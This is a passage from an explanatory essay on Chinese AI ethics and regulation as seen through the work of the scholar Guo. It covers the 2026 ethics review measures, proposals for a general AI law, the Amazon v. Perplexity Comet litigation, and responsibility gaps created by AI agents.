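The change began in September 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms for AI as guidance. The committee had also written the eight governance principles of 2019. The norms set six basic requirements, including human well-being, fairness and privacy, and 18 specific ones for those who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Another of the basic requirements is to strengthen responsibility, which was already one of Guo's two principles.

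A 2022 policy document set the overall direction for ethics in science and technology. Trial measures in 2023 made institutions responsible for reviewing their own work and added outside experts for high-risk cases, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains. The high-risk list includes AI that can mobilise public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions.

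Separate rules on generative AI, which produces text or images, took effect on 15 August 2023 and placed duties on both providers and users. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2024) reports in *人工智能的法律探究* ("A Legal Inquiry into AI") that by 2024 the internet courts in Beijing and Guangzhou had decided first cases on copyright in AI-generated works and on a provider's liability for infringement. So the courts were already settling some questions of responsibility without a general AI law.

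On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for AI ethics review. They apply to AI research and development that may threaten, among other things, human dignity, public order, or life and health. Universities, companies and other organisations that do such work must set up an ethics committee and give it the staff, money and independence it needs. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside service centre.

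Under Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, the delivery company would proceed roughly as follows. The project's leader submits a plan explaining the algorithm and the source of its data, along with an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. At least five committee members meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They approve the project, ask for changes or reject it within 30 days, though complex cases can take longer. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.

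The committee has to consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. On fairness, it asks whether the choice of training data is reasonable and whether the developers have taken steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation". On accountability, it asks whether the system's logs make every stage traceable. Guo's 2018 text makes similar demands and has the same weakness. Under the measures, the committee must judge whether risks are "reasonably" balanced against benefits, but it is given no figure like the two-point limit in the example. Each committee must work out its own limit, although the measures call for ethics standards that could help.

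The committee must normally review an approved project again within 12 months, and can suspend or end it if the risks change. For projects on a special list, the state also arranges a second review by outside experts, and follow-up reviews normally take place at least every six months. A service centre may not carry out both reviews of the same project. This partly answers the objection that companies would be judging themselves, but only for projects on the list.

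The measures also address two gaps that MERICS had found in healthcare. The existing ethics committees did not cover the technology companies that built most medical AI, and in several provinces and cities the committees lacked AI expertise. The measures do less about pressure from the state. The earlier draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required reviewers to confirm that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party, and a committee with that task is unlikely to object to police surveillance.

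Compulsory review can also become a formality, and Zhao Jingwu (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* ("Building a Systematic Ethics Review System for AI"), found that ethics review in China often was one or existed only on paper. Zhao blames unclear purposes, which leave the scope, criteria and procedure of review vague. Zhao would require organisations to form review committees only in sensitive areas of research, reducing coverage to make the remaining reviews more serious. The 2026 measures keep the broad duty but allow a simplified procedure, with as few as two members, when the risks are no greater than those of daily life.

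The system is still new. China Daily (2026) reported that a pilot programme would start in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI. On 19 May, the national cybersecurity standards committee published guidelines on ethical security that cover the whole life of an AI system, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

### A single AI law?

China's AI rules are still spread across many documents. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for self-driving cars and financial AI developed from local experiments into national standards. This approach lets officials learn from mistakes, but a company that works in several fields has to follow several sets of rules.

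Chinese scholars have written at least two drafts of a general AI law. One would require AI developers, providers and users to "prevent and control the possible ethical risks of AI" (CSET's translation), which would make managing ethical risk a general legal duty. Guo had named nearly the same three groups in 2019. When Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed the drafts in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility"), most scholars wanted faster legislation but disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. By June 2026 China had committed to drafting a law, but in early December it had still not passed a comprehensive one.

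In *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, warns against building an AI law around a list of risks. He thinks such lists treat AI as a single thing and encourage people to imagine that bias, unemployment and superintelligence will all arrive together. He divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, what a system can do, and 智, how well it understands and judges. He sees danger when a system can do more than it understands and people give it a task that needs judgement. An opaque, highly autonomous model may be fairly harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. Sun therefore wants regulation to be based on ability, judgement and task together, with requirements that change as the technology develops. He criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by their field of use, which may over-regulate immature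 systems and under-regulate highly autonomous ones.

This is a stronger objection to a fixed list in a statute than to Guo's approach, because a company that keeps measuring can add indicators as its system changes. A list can also include risks that don't arrive together, just as a fire code covers both wiring and stairways even though they may not fail on the same day. Sun also accepts that nobody can observe a machine's judgement directly, so the law has to rely on visible signs, such as whether people can explain and audit its decisions, and these signs are indicators too. But Sun is right that new abilities should prompt a new assessment. If the delivery company lets its software dismiss couriers without a manager's approval, the committee should review the change before the first dismissal, even if the numbers of accidents and late orders have stayed the same.

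## Later views on AI agents, long-term risk and China–US differences

Most of the systems Guo examined in his 2020 book sorted, ranked or predicted. An AI agent takes actions for a user, such as buying goods or trading currencies. Guo took up agents in his article "A New Theory of Rights and Boundaries Between the Collective and Individual". This account relies on his summary of the article, a few sentences long, in an autumn 2025 interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review. He used two examples, a lawsuit over an AI shopping assistant and an experiment with AI traders. In both, he said, humans and algorithms act together in ways that make it less clear who is acting and who is responsible.

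### Amazon's lawsuit over the Comet browser

Guo's first example was Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Guo mistakenly called the case "Comet v. Amazon" and described Comet as a browser extension. The dispute concerns Comet's Assistant feature, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes an appeal court's explanation of how it works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site.

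Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October to Perplexity's chief executive that the company had broken a promise to keep AI agents out of the store until the two sides agreed terms. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, and sued in November. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it had put up a technical barrier in August and that Perplexity had released a version of Comet to get round it within 24 hours. Perplexity replied that users' login details stay on their own devices, and that Amazon cares more about showing users advertisements than about making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon is also a competitor, as it is developing its own shopping assistants.

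The main legal question was whose permission the Assistant needed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law from 1986, prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. Comet's users had authorised the Assistant, but Amazon had not. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California found that Amazon would probably win, whatever its customers had allowed, and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, lifted the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges concluded that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" Amazon.

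On 10 September, the appeal court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its legal argument. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, for breaking the conditions of use that Amazon's customers accept.

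Guo spoke before any of these rulings, but they support his warning that even when a specific case like this one seems solved, the issues go beyond it. The appeal court settled, for the time being, who counts as accessing a website under hacking law. Within seven weeks, the same conflict had returned under contract law and spread to a second agent.

### When nobody clearly answers for the harm

Amazon's lawsuit is mostly about who may access its store, so a hypothetical case better illustrates Guo's concern about responsibility. Suppose a user tells the Assistant to buy one box of detergent and it buys twelve, which the seller refuses to take back. The user didn't choose twelve, nobody at Perplexity knew about the order, and Amazon received what looked like a normal purchase from the user's account. In 2019 Guo had proposed separate duties for developers, providers and users. Perplexity would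 be both developer and provider here, but Amazon would have none of these roles, even if a confusing page on its site caused the mistake.

Guo's second example is Alpha Arena, which he described as an experiment where AI agents trade cryptocurrency autonomously. He gave no details of its rules or results in the interview. Trading adds a difficulty because rules against market manipulation often depend on what the trader intended. An investor might tell an agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent might start placing large buy orders and cancelling them before anyone accepts, which makes other traders think demand is rising. A person who did this deliberately would be manipulating the market. But if neither the investor nor the company that built the agent had thought of the tactic, a court would struggle to find an intention in the software, and it would be unclear whether anyone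 had committed the offence even though other traders had lost money.

This is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or organisation can readily be held responsible. Guo attributes such gaps to decisions made in "hybrid human–machine processes". He added that an agent that browses a shopping site could also be active in a financial market or in customer service disputes. If each field of law adopts its own solution, the same software could count as a tool in one and as something closer to an employee in another. In 2018 he had asked developers to watch for dangers that arise when several AI systems work together. For example, many trading agents could each sell for a sensible reason and together cause a market crash.

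Lawmakers can close many of these gaps by making a named party liable regardless of fault, as Shenzhen did for driverless cars, or by penalising people who deploy an agent without adequate limits. The trading example therefore supports changing the rules, but gives no reason to think that responsibility is impossible. Guo similarly concluded that legal concepts such as agency and accountability "need updating".

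### Can existing law stretch far enough?

The appeal court's ruling is a recent example of the opposite approach, which fits agents into existing legal categories. The judges treated the Assistant as something a person uses, like an ordinary browser, so they needed no new legal concept and did not have to decide whether software can have intentions or rights. The approach also protects users' choices. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

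The judges did not find the question easy, however. At the June hearing, they had pushed back on Perplexity's argument that agents gain authorised access through their users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). In remarks reported by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then goes in itself, and Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" and said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

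The court's explanation of the Assistant is compatible with Tung's version, because the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as directions from the user. The user says what she wants, and the servers determine how to get it. The Software & Information Industry Association argued that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control. It said the ruling makes it very uncertain when an agent's operator has to answer for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association sided with Amazon, but the detergent example supports its point, since a court would still have to decide who pays for the eleven unwanted boxes even if the user was the one who accessed the site.

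Treating an agent as a tool will also become less convincing as agents need less direction. Someone who asks an agent for a box of detergent has directed that purchase, but someone who tells it in January to keep the house supplied has much less to do with what it buys in December.

Agency law, another existing category, covers people who act for others, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. The broker's authorised acts bind the client, and the broker owes the client loyalty. If the broker exceeds his instructions, the client can sue him. Software has no money and cannot be sued, so the client would need somebody else to claim from. Su and Teo, in *Can AI Agents have Rights*, test whether the foundations of agency law could apply to AI agents. They also consider whether giving agents rights, with duties attached, could help with liability problems, and they separate this from whether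 an agent is conscious or a moral person. One objection they discuss is that the law could impose duties on AI systems without giving them rights.

Guo spoke of a world in which "not all actors are human", but he did not propose rights for AI in the interview. In the Comet rulings, two courts were able to use existing legal categories to decide who may access a website, though they reached opposite results. His case for new thinking is stronger when the question is who should be liable for a mistake.

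### Yan Fu and the boundary between group and self

Guo compares the present with the time when the Chinese scholar Yan Fu (严复) translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which argues that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Yan Fu published his translation in 1903 as 群己权界论. 群 means the group, 己 means the self, 权 can mean either a right or power, and 界 means a boundary. According to Guo, Yan Fu coined this term for the boundary between the collective and the individual because he needed new words for a changing reality. The English title of Guo's article closely follows Yan Fu's title.

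An AI agent is hard to place on either side of this boundary. If the Assistant is part of how a user runs her own life, Amazon's ban restricts her freedom to shop as she likes. If it acts for a company with its own interests, Amazon is turning away another business. Perplexity argued for the first view. Amazon argued for the second and compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Mill had no reason to consider something that acts for one person on another party's instructions.

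The comparison with Yan Fu is a less exact guide to what lawyers should do next. Yan Fu had to find Chinese words for a finished argument. Lawyers today already have words such as "tool", "agent" and "user", but they disagree about which one describes the software. A new word would help only after they agreed on its meaning, and Guo did not suggest one in the interview.

He named two ideas from the article, the "Delta framework" and human flourishing, as the broader background people need when thinking about current disputes, but he defined neither. Human flourishing usually means that a person's life goes well as a whole, which is close to the "well-being of human person" in the title of his 2020 essay. Without a definition of the Delta framework, readers can't tell from the interview whether it would help a judge decide a case like Comet.

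### Law in China and the United States

Guo begins his comparison of the two countries with his own education. In Beijing, he said, teachers closely connected law with state-building, economic development and social stability, while Harvard emphasised constitutionalism, individual rights and the adversarial system, in which opposing sides argue their case. The Chinese system showed him clearly how a state uses law to structure markets, guide behaviour and carry out its priorities. It also made him feel the urgency of rights and procedure, which he studied more systematically in the United States.

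Guo sees law as a "contested field" where political, economic and moral projects compete. He does not conclude that one country uses law as an instrument while the other uses it to protect rights. China's company law, for example, closely resembles that of Delaware, the American state whose law governs many large companies, but follows a different logic. In his view, when China turned state enterprises into corporations, the central government was negotiating with local governments and Party bodies over who would control the assets, not trying and failing to copy Western companies. Strong Party committees inside companies are part of that design.

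American law is also partly instrumental. Judge Smith's reasons for lifting the injunction included the development of a new technology, which is a public aim rather than an individual right. The two systems do differ, but this is a good reason to treat the difference as one of emphasis.

Guo's work on state enterprises also explains his interest in who controls AI companies. State-owned enterprises have historically dominated energy, banking and telecommunications in China, but many leading AI companies began as private or partly private businesses, even if they keep close ties to the state. Guo asked how the Party-state will fit these companies into its long-term economic and political strategy without stifling innovation, but he did not predict an answer. If his account of earlier reforms is right, a list of shareholders alone will not show who controls an AI company.

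Control matters to Guo partly because of value alignment, which means making an AI system follow chosen human values. Much technical work concerns how to do this, while Guo asked "whose values will guide these systems" as banks, social media companies and government bodies come to rely on them. China has officially answered this in part by requiring recommendation services to promote "socialist core values". But a system can follow its assigned values and still wrong the people it affects, so successful alignment alone would not satisfy Guo's principle of fundamental human interests. The same is true when a private company chooses the values, since most of the people affected had no part in the choice.

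### Teaching and work across borders

For many years Guo and William Alford, a Harvard expert on Chinese law, taught a joint class for students from Harvard and Renmin. The students negotiated disputes such as World Trade Organization cases, with the Harvard students representing the Chinese government and the Renmin students representing the United States. Guo thought this helped the students understand the other side's reasoning.

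Guo believes that people in China and the US "disagree about which questions are thinkable", as well as about the answers. Many Chinese students never encounter certain debates that Americans take for granted, and the reverse is also true. He said law can help if it gives both sides a language for discussing these differences. Trade disputes are a relatively easy place to start because both governments have already accepted shared trade rules, whereas they have no comparable rules for AI.

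The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists Guo as a speaker at its 2023 AI Governance Global conference, in a session meant to connect academics with practitioners. At Harvard he has continued his research on law, AI, corporations and human rights, according to the Fairbank Center. In the interview he said he expected companies to take part in "transnational AI governance regimes", but did not say what such a regime should require.

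### Advanced AI and long-term risk

According to 民商法律网's notice of Guo's 2020 book, AI's deep involvement in human decisions has led to both short-term and long-term ethical problems, but the notice doesn't specify which are which. A heading in the book's introduction refers to the "ultimate dilemma" of AI ethics, but the heading alone doesn't show that this dilemma concerns the distant future.

Neither the 2025 interview nor the notice covers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), humans losing control of AI, or a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Guo's 2018 comparison with nuclear technology was about the monitoring of software, and "autonomy" in the notice does not mean that a system escapes its operators' control. None of this shows how likely he thinks these risks are.

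Guo did discuss a long-term danger to the rule of law. He thinks its aim is to protect markets, families and social life with stable, public rules, so that a ruler or a political struggle cannot suddenly disrupt them. He named AI as one of several pressures on that aim, along with authoritarian resurgence, rivalry between the United States and China, ecological crisis and growing inequality. He also compared AI to electricity and the internet, which other activities depend on, so a change in AI could affect finance, logistics and public services at the same time. Courts and statutes could remain in place while private systems make more of the important decisions. Guo wants lawyers to face that change openly instead of "merely preserving the shell of past arrangements".
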